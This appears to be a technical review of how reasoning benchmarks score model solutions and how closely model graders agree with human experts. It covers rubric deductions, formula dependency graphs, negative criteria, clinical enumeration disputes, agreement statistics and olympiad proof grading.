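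A sample problem from Zheng and colleagues has a step of this kind. The solver must combine 78, 2, 13, 91, 1 and 30 to make 6 in the way that earns the most points. Each addition or subtraction earns one point, each multiplication or division earns two, and reaching 6 earns six more. The last of the four skeleton steps is to verify that the final expression is correct and achieves the maximum. A solution with the wrong answer can't complete that step, so a wrong answer lowers the grade by 3 points directly and by another 7/4 through the skeleton, or 4.75 in all.

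The reference answer to this problem is also wrong. It gives (78/2/13) + (91 − 1)/30, which earns 14 points, as the maximum. But (30 × 13 + 78 × 2)/91 × 1 also equals 6, uses each number once and earns 15. A solver that found this better combination would get zero from single-answer grading. Under the rubric, it would also lose the answer points but could still earn most of the points for steps.

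### Valid solutions by another route

Skeleton matching can also give a correct solution a low score. A correct proof that uses a different method and shares only one of the five expected steps scores 7 × (1/5) + 3 = 4.4, less than Solution B gets for two steps and a guess. Zheng and colleagues accept paraphrases and describe the skeleton steps as necessary, but for many problems a step is necessary only within one method.

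Zheng and colleagues found some evidence of this problem when they compared two ways of using Gemini 3 Pro as a grader. They measured its agreement with the human scores using a form of kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.436 when the grader had the skeleton and 0.608 when it had only the problem and the final answer. They suggest that the grader without the skeleton was better at recognising valid alternative routes.

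That explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the design very well. The annotators were also supposed to count skeleton steps, so their scores should have the same bias against other methods, unless they were lenient. The skeleton-based score appears to include large deductions for length and early errors, and this kind of kappa falls when one grader's scores are consistently lower, even if both graders rank the solutions identically. The deductions can't explain everything, because the grader without the skeleton also did better on rank correlations.

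### Deductions for the first error

The benchmark's automatic score for process is harsher than the human rubric. The model grader marks each step of a solution valid or invalid, and the base score is ten times the share of valid steps. Zheng and colleagues then make two deductions from it.

One deduction is for length. For a solution with n steps and a reference with L steps, let r = |n − L|/L. The deduction is 4reʳ, multiplied by 1.5 if the solution is too short, with a maximum of 3 points. Against a five-step reference, a six-step solution loses about one point and a ten-step solution loses three, even if every step is correct.

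The other deduction depends on where the first invalid step occurs, since later steps may build on its error. It is 5 points for an error at step 1, shrinks according to how often the tested models had already gone wrong by each later step, and is zero after step 25. This rule separates an argument that fails at the start from one that fails near the end, which a plain average of step marks cannot do. However, it doesn't account for whether later steps used the faulty one, so a harmless slip at step 1 loses as many points as a false assumption there that the whole argument depends on. A solver can also reduce this deduction by opening with a few trivial steps, although the length deduction may cancel the gain.

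The scale of this score matters for one of the paper's main findings. Fourteen models produced 2,100 solutions, of which 996 had the right final answer. The paper calls 66 of those 996 (6.6%) "lucky guesses" because they scored 3 or less for process. That score is on the automatic scale from 0 to 10, after both deductions and with no points for the answer, not on the human rubric's 7-point scale for process. A solution can score this low even if most of its steps are valid. If it has ten steps, the reference has five, and only the first step is invalid, the score is 9 − 3 − 5 = 1.

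Some of the 66 cases may therefore be mostly sound solutions with an early slip and too many steps, so 66 is not a count of false positives. Conversely, a long solution with one fatal gap near the end could score well above 3.

The deductions also seem to produce the paper's broader conclusion that answer scores overstate the quality of reasoning. The abstract compares the highest answer score, 5.8 out of 10, with the average overall score, 4.36. The highest overall score was 5.14, and the average answer score was about 4.7 (996 right answers in 2,100). The gap is much smaller between the two highest scores, or between the two averages.

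The overall score is 70% process and 30% answer, which implies an average process score of about 4.2. According to Zheng and colleagues, the deductions removed roughly 2.7 to 3.2 points. Without them, the process score would average around 7, well above the score for answers. Some of the deduction for early errors may be deserved, but the length deduction is a poor measure of whether an argument is sound.

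### Graphs of dependent formulas

A step's position in a list is only a rough guide to what depends on it. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM-Physics*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, record the dependencies directly. They turn each reference solution into a graph whose nodes are formulas, with an arrow from each formula to those that follow from it. A solver gets credit for every formula it writes correctly and for all the formulas that lead to it. If F is the set of formulas in the graph, M the set that the solver matched, and Anc(M) the set of formulas on which those depend, the score is

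S = |M ∪ Anc(M)| / |F|.

Suppose formula 3 follows from formula 1, formula 4 follows from formula 2, and formula 5 needs both 3 and 4. A solver writes only formula 4. Strict matching gives the answer 1/5. A rule that also credits everything earlier in the list gives it 4/5, including credit for formulas 1 and 3, which the solver may never have considered. The graph gives it 2/5, for formula 4 and for formula 2, from which it follows.

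A program compares the formulas without a model grader. It substitutes known constants, assigns random values to all but one variable, and solves both equations for the remaining variable. It accepts two formulas as equivalent after at least ten successful trials without a mismatch. This method allows for differences in notation and skipped algebra. But the program cannot assess prose explaining why a physical law applies, and it can reject formulas that are equivalent only in the context of the problem.

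A solver who correctly guesses the final answer also loses no points. The final formula depends, directly or indirectly, on all the others, and the instructions for building the graphs require full marks for a right answer. One published example asks for the charge density that produces a given electric field, and then for the total charge Q. Its graph has 24 formulas, the last of which is Q = 0. Under the scoring formula, a response that contained only "Q = 0" would get 24 out of 24, including full credit for a charge density that it never mentioned.

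The reference solution to this example has an error of its own. The field is Ae^(−br)/r, and the tenth formula correctly gives its divergence away from the origin as Ae^(−br)/r² − Abe^(−br)/r. The twelfth formula replaces this with −Abe^(−br)/r² plus a spike of charge at the origin. That is the divergence of a different field, Ae^(−br)/r², so the stated charge density is wrong. The reference solution still reaches the right answer because the total charge happens to be zero for both fields. Process grading is meant to detect this kind of unsound step.

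Zhao and colleagues prove that their rule is the only one that credits every matched formula, everything that leads to a credited formula, and nothing else. These conditions almost state the rule themselves, and the proof does not show that a solver who wrote a formula must have known how to derive it.

On this benchmark, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 54.1% by steps and 29.4% by final answers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that final-answer grading "severely underestimates reasoning ability". But a right answer gets full marks for steps and a wrong answer can still get some, so the average step score can hardly be lower than the answer score. ReasoningMath-Plus supports the opposite conclusion because its deductions push process scores down. Because the scoring rules largely determine the direction of each gap, neither is good evidence about whether models reason better or worse than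 their answers suggest.

Comparison with human scores is also inconclusive. Experts scored 70 solutions by one model, and the rank correlation with their scores was 0.346 for the graph method and 0.294 for a model grader that marked each solution right or wrong. With so few solutions, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so the graph method's advantage could easily be due to chance.

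### Criteria that subtract points

The designs so far mainly reward what a solution contains, but some rubrics also include criteria with negative weights. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) uses negative criteria to grade military planning, where no single answer is correct. A model reads ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and writes a brief that sets out the problem, constraints and risks. The ten scenarios have 1,257 pass-or-fail criteria in total.

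Positive criteria add 9, 5 or 2 points according to their importance, and negative criteria subtract 5 or 9. As in Autorubric, the score is the net total divided by the points available on the positive criteria alone.

Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria, worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and one negative criterion that gives −9 for a mistake. A brief that meets the first two criteria and avoids the mistake scores 14 out of a possible 16, or 0.875. A brief that meets all three but makes the mistake scores 7/16, or about 0.44. A brief that makes the mistake and meets none of the positive criteria scores −9/16, or about −0.56. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues allow scores below zero because a minimum of zero would hide some of these mistakes.

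One negative criterion penalizes a brief for treating an attribution to Iranian proxies as confirmed when the intelligence summary gives it only moderate confidence. A checklist of required facts might give that brief full credit for mentioning the attribution. The rubric's author had to anticipate this overconfidence to penalize it. A brief loses no points for a mistake that nobody listed, and only 157 of the 1,257 criteria are negative.

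A positive criterion tests whether something is present in the brief, so a false statement elsewhere does not make it fail. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the grader's explanations for failed positive criteria by keyword. They classed 60.2% as omissions and 1.6% as incorrect or unsupported content, with 28% unassigned, and concluded that models mostly leave things out. These figures would look much the same even if the briefs contained many errors not listed in the rubric. Models also made more than a quarter of the mistakes listed in the negative criteria, or about four per brief.

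The large deductions may also be the least reliable part of the score. Experts checked 22 verdicts on criteria worth −9. Taken at face value, the published percentages imply that the experts found the mistake in two cases and the model grader in ten. The wording caused some of this disagreement, since a "pass" on a negative criterion meant the mistake was present. The team corrected 13 confusingly worded criteria before grading the main set of briefs.

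### Lists that reward naming everything

A rubric that only adds points encourages solvers to mention as much as possible. This problem is central to a dispute about medical reasoning. The final version of *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested o1-preview on five cases about managing a patient's care. The model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources.

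The objection comes from allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, which reproduces a letter the journal published online. One question in the rubric, about a patient with unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items. A scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, and so does screening for food insecurity. No item subtracts points for an unnecessary or inappropriate test. The letter argues that a model can therefore score well by listing everything, while a physician who names a few well-chosen tests cannot. According to the letter, another question, on antibiotics, gives zero points for clinically wrong choices but does not deduct any.

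Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of 19 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary tests. A physician names seven of the items and nothing else, while a model names 18 of them and 15 unnecessary tests. The physician scores 37% and the model scores 95%. If the rubric deducted half a point for each unnecessary test, the model would score 55%, and its lead would shrink from 58 percentage points to 18.

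The letter also argues that, across the experiments in the *Science* paper, the model's lead is small or absent where the score requires focused judgment. Two of its examples support this less than they seem to. In the six diagnostic cases described above, where the model could name only three diagnoses, its estimated lead over physicians with conventional resources was still 20.2 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9, so the result mainly shows that six cases are too few to settle the question. The second example is the share of dangerous diagnoses that each response included. Long lists should help there too, yet the model had no significant lead.

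Several facts in the paper count against the objection. The rubrics came from an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, and were not written with o1-preview in mind. Experts developed them through a Delphi process, revising their judgments over several rounds. The two physicians who graded the model's responses also agreed well, with a kappa of 0.71. GPT-4 scored only 42% on the same cases, so writing like a language model was not enough for a high score, although o1-preview's answers may have been longer than GPT-4's.

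In another experiment, Brodeur and colleagues used records of real emergency patients and limited every list to five diagnoses, so long lists could not help. They did not tell the graders which lists came from a model. At the first assessment, o1 included the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, against 55.3% and 50.0% for two physicians. By admission to hospital, the figures were 81.6%, 78.9% and 69.7%. This supports the claim that the model is good at diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the 55-point gap on management cases is real.

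Agreement between graders also doesn't show that a test is appropriate, since two physicians can agree perfectly that a response names a test without asking whether anyone should order it. Another weakness of the comparison, also raised in the letter, is that the physicians' scores came from the earlier trial, which used different graders. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that tidy cases and questions written for teaching may overstate how well models would perform with real clinical data, and they call for trials with patients.

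The management result is good evidence that the model named far more of the items on the experts' list, but much weaker evidence that it would choose better care. A fairer evaluation would regrade the same answers with a length limit or a penalty for unnecessary tests.

MA-Bench gives some indication of what a length limit would do. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cut off every brief at 3,000 words, which lowered the rank correlation between a model's average length and its score from 0.70 to 0.26. Removing the limit raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.123 but hardly changed the models' ranking. The benchmark compared only language models, which tend to write a lot. A limit could affect the comparison much more when one side writes long answers and the other writes short ones, as in the clinical study.

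## What does it mean for a grader to agree with people?

To check a model grader, researchers usually have people score some of the same responses and then measure how closely the two sets of scores match. Many papers report the match as a single number, but the common statistics measure different things. For example, a grader that misses every bad solution can still agree with people 80% of the time, and a grader whose scores correlate perfectly with people's can still give a different score on every response. The result also depends on who the people are and how closely they agree with each other.

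### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose each response i has a score hᵢ from a person and a score gᵢ from a model grader. Percentage agreement is the share of responses for which gᵢ = hᵢ. It doesn't correct for chance matches. If the person passes 80 of 100 solutions and the grader passes all 100, agreement is 80%, even though the grader has caught none of the 20 solutions the person failed.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

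κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders kept their overall pass rates but assigned passes at random. In the example, the person passes 80% and the grader 100%, so pₑ = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and κ = 0. A better grader might fail 15 of the 20 bad solutions and 5 of the 80 good ones. Its agreement is 90%, pₑ is 0.68, and κ is 0.22/0.32 = 0.69.

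Kappa also depends on the share of solutions that deserve a pass. If that share were 95% and the better grader kept the same error rates on good and bad work, its agreement would rise to 93% but its kappa would fall to 0.48. Kappas from benchmarks with different pass rates are therefore hard to compare. Percent agreement is even harder to interpret on its own. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median agreement with experts of 83% across 13 studies, but a grader could reach that figure either by grading well or by passing nearly everything.

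Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated both percent agreement and kappa for 21 model graders on three benchmarks. The graders all used the same rubric to compare two responses at a time, and gave a verdict instead of points. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with 84.9% agreement. Across the 21 graders, percent agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa multiplied by 100.

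Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap between 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511, can explain only part of it. They put chance agreement at about one-third because there are three possible verdicts (either response, or a tie). At that level, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The percentage excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. A kappa of 0.511 corresponds to about 67% agreement over all comparisons, so the excluded ties probably account for around half of the gap.

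Ordinary kappa treats a near miss like a distant one, which is a poor fit for points on a rubric. Quadratic-weighted kappa uses squared differences instead:

κ_w = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average squared difference between the two scores for the same response, and Dₑ is the average when every human score is paired with every grader score. Suppose a person gives four solutions 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, one grader gives 1, 1, 2 and 3, and another gives 3, 1, 2 and 3. Both graders match the person on three of the four solutions and have an ordinary kappa of 0.67. The first grader's weighted kappa is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.88, and the second's is 1 − 2.25/2.5 = 0.10. Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but can handle more than two graders and missing scores.

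### Perfect correlation, wrong scores

Mean absolute error is the average size of the grader's mistakes, in points:

MAE = (|g₁ − h₁| + … + |g_N − h_N|) / N.

Mean absolute error (MAE) doesn't show whether a grader is too harsh or too generous. The average signed difference, or bias, does, but errors in opposite directions cancel. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), model graders rated the sentiment of sentences on a seven-point scale. The size of their bias averaged only 0.07 points, but their MAE was 0.37. A grader with a small MAE can also be useless. If every solution deserves 6 or 7 points, a grader that always gives 6.5 has an MAE of only 0.5, but its scores don't distinguish between any two solutions.

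Pearson's correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. With ḡ and h̄ as the average scores,

r = Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)(hᵢ − h̄) / √[Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²].

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. Neither changes if the grader adds a constant to every score. Suppose a person gives four solutions 2, 4, 6 and 8 points out of ten, and the grader gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10. Both correlations are 1, but every score from the grader is two points too high. With a pass mark of 7, the grader passes the solution the person gave 6.

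The intraclass correlation, or ICC, can take such an offset into account. Let V be the variance between solutions, L the variance that comes from some graders being more lenient than others, and E the variance of the remaining disagreement. The version for absolute agreement between single graders is

ICC = V / (V + L + E).

In the example, V is 6.67, L is 2 and E is 0, so the ICC is 0.77. Many readers would accept that figure, although the grader never gives a correct score. Another version of the ICC leaves out L and would give 1, so a paper needs to state which version it used.

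Correlations and ICCs also depend on how much the solutions differ in quality. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, notes that correlation drops when scores span a narrow range, even if the graders agree closely. Adding some very good and very bad solutions to a test set usually raises both statistics without any change in the grader.

### Right on average, wrong on single solutions

Some papers first average the scores for each solver and then correlate the averages. Suppose that a grader gives the wrong verdict on 30% of solutions, good and bad alike. If a solver's true pass rate is p, the grader's expected pass rate for that solver is

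0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

For four solvers with true success rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, the grader would report about 62%, 54%, 46% and 38%. With enough solutions per solver, the correlation between the true and reported rates approaches 1, even though three in ten verdicts are wrong and kappa over all the solutions is only 0.40.

Averaging scores does not remove grading errors that affect one system more than the others. In *FindLink* (2026), which tests how well models assess scientific connections, the average scores that people and a model grader gave to 12 systems had a correlation of 0.958. Yet people gave one system, Hunyuan-7B, an average of 3.48 out of 5, while the grader gave it 2.25.

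A preregistered study, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), measured agreement on single verdicts and on the ranking of systems for five model graders that compared responses from nine systems. The median kappa for single verdicts was 0.217, and the median Kendall's tau for the rankings was 0.667. Tau is the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so the median grader reversed 6 of the 36 pairs. The worst grader had a tau of 0.167, which means it reversed 15 pairs.

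Agreement with people on average scores may be enough for a leaderboard, but training requires agreement on single responses because each response gets its own reward. This difference can affect which grader to choose. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that graders rank quite differently when tested on single responses than when tested on whole systems.

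### The human ceiling

People often disagree about scores, especially for long written arguments. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, cites an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by 6.47 points on average, and only 42% of marks were within one point of the exam's mean. No model could agree closely with all 23 graders. A model's agreement score is therefore hard to interpret without the human ceiling, which is the level of agreement that one competent person reaches with the others.

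The comparison is fair, however, only if the grader and the people are tested against the same kind of label. Researchers often test a grader against a pooled label, such as the mean or median of several people's scores. Suppose that each person's score is a true value plus an independent random error, and that both have a variance of 1. The correlation between two people is then 0.50. Averaging three people's scores reduces the error, so a fourth person's correlation with that mean is 1/√(2 × 4/3) = 0.61. A model grader exactly as accurate as one person would also reach 0.61, but would seem more accurate than a person if its score were compared with the 0.50 between two people.

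*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) makes this comparison and finds that a model grader tracked the mean of 16 experts better than single experts tracked one another. Under the assumptions above, a grader no better than one expert would have a correlation of 0.69 with that mean. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports a similar advantage for its grader but suggests that averaging the human scores likely caused it.

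A fairer method is to hold out each person in turn and compare their ratings with the pooled label of the rest. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to three kinds of software work: 1,163 code summaries with three raters each, 400 descriptions of code changes with six, and 124 code snippets with nine. For the snippets, which people rated for readability, the model Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the pooled label, which was higher than the 0.23 among people but lower than the 0.40 for a held-out person.

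There were nine such comparisons across the tasks and rating criteria. The best model grader from the original studies trailed the held-out person in all nine, and the gap was significant in seven. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each trailed significantly in all nine. Part of their shortfall may come from consistently stricter or more lenient scoring, which lowers alpha but would not affect a correlation. The team also reused prompts written for older models.

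Some earlier studies had found that models beat people on the most disputed items. A paper by He and colleagues shows that this can be an illusion. When GPT-4 judged how well disputed descriptions of code changes explained the reason for the change, its alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among people. But a held-out person had an alpha of 0.57, which was not significantly different from GPT-4's.

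The other illusion comes from how the items are chosen. Agreement among the three raters was close to zero on code summaries to which they had all given different scores, because the researchers had picked those summaries for that disagreement. GPT-4-turbo, which played no part in the selection, had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the pooled label. To test the effect of selection, the researchers put a held-out person in the model's place and chose the disputed summaries based on disagreement between the other two raters. That person had a lead of 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python, larger than GPT-4-turbo's leads of 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

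### Can a model replace one of the people?

Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 model graders on 1,994 answers. The graders and three people compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The team first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the mean human score, and 36 graders passed. It then calculated each grader's kappa with each person separately, which removes the advantage of a pooled label. The result is a z-score,

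z = (κ_model − μ_human) / σ_human,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between people. Of the 36 graders, 23 were within one standard deviation of the human mean and four were above that range. The other nine failed, including GPT-4o, despite its correlation of 0.818.

Han and colleagues call the top four "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more reliable than people or oversimplify difficult cases. The lead may be too small to need either explanation. Three people form only three pairs, so σ is calculated from three numbers. The baseline is also unclear, because the paper gives the average human kappa as 0.801, yet GPT-4.1 has a positive z-score of 0.41 with a kappa of 0.792. The z-scores imply a human average nearer 0.78. None of the four exceeds 0.801 by more than 0.012. Checking an answer against a reference is also fairly easy, and people will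 probably agree less about the quality of a derivation.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns the comparison between a model and people into a pass-or-fail test. It leaves out each person in turn and measures whether the model or that person better matches the others. The model is allowed to do slightly worse than the person because it is cheaper. It wins if the data rule out a shortfall larger than this allowance, and it passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

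Nagl and colleagues used a version of this test on 45 legal solutions, 15 of them from language models. Three blind reviewers, from a group of five, scored each solution out of 100 on the same rubric as the model grader. GPT-5.4-mini had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' mean, a kappa of 0.60 for pass or fail, and an MAE of 10.8 points. Its average bias was almost zero. The reviewers' highest and lowest scores for a solution differed by 23.9 points on average. Their ICC of 0.84 describes the average of several reviewers. If that means three, the ICC for a single reviewer would be about 0.64.

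Judged against the score from the person who wrote the task, GPT-5.4-mini matched or beat three of the five reviewers on solutions written by people, with or without AI help, but none on solutions written by models. The second result is more relevant to benchmarks of language models but less certain, because it is based on half as many solutions. Nagl and colleagues report a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.95 for the main grader's winning rate.

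Both versions of the test need the same people to score many responses. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws several human scores for each item, swaps one for the model's score, and checks whether disagreement within the group grows by more than 10%. If alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so to pass, alpha for the mixed group must be reliably above 0.56. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases. With the best of five prompting techniques for each case, they passed in 95, although choosing a technique after seeing the results favours the model. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so a model that passes on one task may well fail on another.

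### Consistent graders can still be wrong

Reliability is how consistent a score stays when the grading is repeated or the grader is changed. Validity is how well the score measures what it is supposed to measure. Norman and colleagues found graders with high reliability but little validity. They showed each pair of responses in both orders and repeated the procedure several times. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts each time, with an alpha of 0.992 between runs on MT-Bench. But it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time, while a grader without position bias would choose it half the time.

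On JudgeBench, where the labels depend on objective correctness, reversing the order of the responses changed this model's verdict for 37% of pairs, and its kappa was 0.289. Graders' rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench. Agreement with people's preferences was evidently a poor guide to whether this grader could recognise a correct response.

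A group of people can also be reliable without measuring what the researchers want. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers had already rated the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then rated the same summaries. Across the four qualities, its ratings had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' mean and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' mean.

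The correlation between one crowdworker and the mean of the other four was 0.61 to 0.63, and the estimated reliability of the crowdworkers' mean rating was about 0.83, so they were not answering at random. The experts' mean predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did. Enlarging the grader from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters raised its average correlation with experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left its correlation with crowdworkers near zero.

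Narayanan then measured how much of the variation in ratings depended on which system wrote the summary. The share was 18% to 34% for experts. For crowdworkers it was about 1%, which is what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings varied more with the source article. They would therefore be a poor basis for ranking the 16 systems, however consistent they were.

This does not prove that the experts were right. In a second round, the experts could see each other's earlier scores, and their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The increase may reflect some corrected mistakes and some conformity. The study covers only one dataset and one family of models, but that is enough to show that a claim of "agreement with humans" is incomplete unless the paper specifies which humans.

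### When people and models share a mistake

Low agreement with experts who judge the reasoning well is strong evidence against a grader, but high agreement is weaker evidence in its favour, because the experts may miss the same faults. Suppose 100 solutions all have the right final answer. Sixty are sound, 20 have an obvious gap, and 20 have a gap hidden by fluent writing. A hurried expert and a model grader both fail the 20 with obvious gaps and pass the other 80. Agreement is 100%, and kappa, the correlation and the ICC are all 1, but 20 of the 80 passes (25%) are false positives. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues more generally that matching human labels means nothing if the labels are invalid.

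People and models may also reward the same surface features. In the legal benchmark, Nagl and colleagues measured how much each solution's wording overlapped with the reference solution. One measure correlated at 0.61 with the model grader's scores and, on the smaller set that people marked, at about 0.72 with the human scores. Some overlap is legitimate because good solutions cite the same statutes. But the correlations don't show whether the graders rewarded sound legal reasoning or familiar phrasing, and agreement between people and the model would be high in either case.

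Adding more model graders gives only limited protection against grading errors. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two model graders shared about two-thirds of their errors. Where they disagreed about whether an answer was right, people disagreed 27% of the time, compared with about 3% where the models agreed. Disagreement between models can help find difficult cases, but it can't reveal errors they all make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which the larger, more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

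To detect mistakes that graders share with people, researchers need solutions with known faults, such as a sound derivation into which they have inserted an error. They can then count how many of the faults each grader finds, and they should give human graders the same test.

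## How closely do model graders match experts on mathematical proofs?

Proofs are the strictest test of a grader because it must judge the reasoning itself and can't rely on a matching final answer. In tests from 2026, several model graders given a reference solution matched experts' pass-or-fail verdicts on about 85% of olympiad proofs. They did worse on partial credit and on proofs with planted errors. On university-level proofs, even the grader closest to the experts passed more than a third of those the experts had failed.

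One problem from IMO-Bench, a set of benchmarks at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), asks for every strictly increasing function g from the real numbers onto the real numbers with g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 assumed that g was linear, found g(x) = 5x and declared it the only solution. The answer is right, but the argument doesn't rule out nonlinear functions. Luong, Hwang and colleagues, who introduced IMO-Bench in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), explain that the solution would earn little or no credit in a competition.

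### Answer scores and proof scores

IMO-Bench has 400 problems with short answers and 60 that require a full proof, 30 basic and 30 advanced. A model grader checked the short answers, and experts marked the proofs out of 7. The solvers in this table produced their responses in August and September 2025.

| Solver | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
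| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |

Gemini Deep Think scored 80.0% on the answers and 65.7% on the advanced proofs, but as with the two FrontierScience sets, the problems were different, so the gap does not measure how often right answers rested on bad reasoning. The proof scores also include partial credit, and the model scored higher on the basic proofs than on the answers.

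When both models attempted the same problems, Grok 4 trailed Deep Think by 7 points on final answers, but by 42 points on basic proofs and 47 on advanced ones. Most of the difference between them evidently didn't show up in their final answers. Luong and colleagues describe the benchmarks' role in Deep Think's development as crucial, which may explain some of its lead.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' accuracy fell when a correct final answer also needed a valid proof. People judged the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers to recent competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had found similar numbers of correct answers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30% when a valid proof was also required.

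### Agreement per solver and agreement per proof

Luong and colleagues also built a proof grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It received the problem, a reference solution and a marking scheme, and gave each proof 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.96 on the basic set and 0.93 on the advanced set.

Both figures are per solver. The team averaged each solver's scores over 30 problems and then correlated the averages for 14 solvers. Even large random errors on single proofs would barely lower such a correlation. Suppose that each of the grader's scores is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points out of 7. Over 30 problems, the error in a solver's average shrinks to 2/√30 = 0.37 points, or about 5.2 percentage points. The experts' averages for the solvers on the advanced set had a standard deviation of about 16.5 percentage points, so the correlation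 would be

16.5 / √(16.5² + 5.2²) = 0.95.

The correlation also depends heavily on one solver, Deep Think, which scored 28 points more than the next best and accounts for over half of the variance between solvers. The correlation was 0.87 across 170 internal systems that the team built while preparing for the 2025 olympiad.

The per-proof results come from a third benchmark, IMO-GradingBench, which contains 1,000 proofs that experts marked individually. Each grader sorted the proofs into four categories of roughly equal size: correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best grader, o3, put 54.0% of the proofs in the right category. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced the earlier correlations above 0.9, did so for 44.3%, and its scores were off by an average of 2.1 points out of 7. The same model had matched human grading on 791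 of 800 responses when it graded short answers.

The comparison between 0.93 and 44.3% exaggerates the effect of averaging, because the graders of the 1,000 proofs had no reference solution or marking scheme. Luong and colleagues mention both differences and recommend human checks when the grade of an individual proof matters. The proof grader was probably adequate for ranking solvers that differ as much as these 14.

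### Pass or fail on olympiad proofs

Agreement is higher when graders only have to judge whether a proof is correct. For the Open Proof Corpus, 13 judges who had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of national selection labelled 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. When two judges labelled the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 89.3%, and the majority verdict of five GPT-5 runs agreed on 90.8%.

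If judges make mistakes independently, 90.4% agreement between two human judges means that each is wrong on about 5% of proofs, and GPT-5's 89.3% implies that it was wrong on about 6%. This supports the paper's conclusion that the best models judge about as well as people on this task. But the mistakes may not be independent, because people and models may overlook the same errors in a proof, and most disagreements between judges came from an error that one of them had missed. Not every model tested did as well as GPT-5. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, below the 64% that a grader would have scored by failing every proof, since only 36% of the test proofs were correct.

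In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested newer graders on proofs from IMO-GradingBench. The graders had a reference solution but not the marking scheme. A proof passed if it earned at least 6 points. This table gives the results from May 2026 on a sample of 200 proofs.

| Grader | Verdicts matching experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 |
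| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 84.0% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 |

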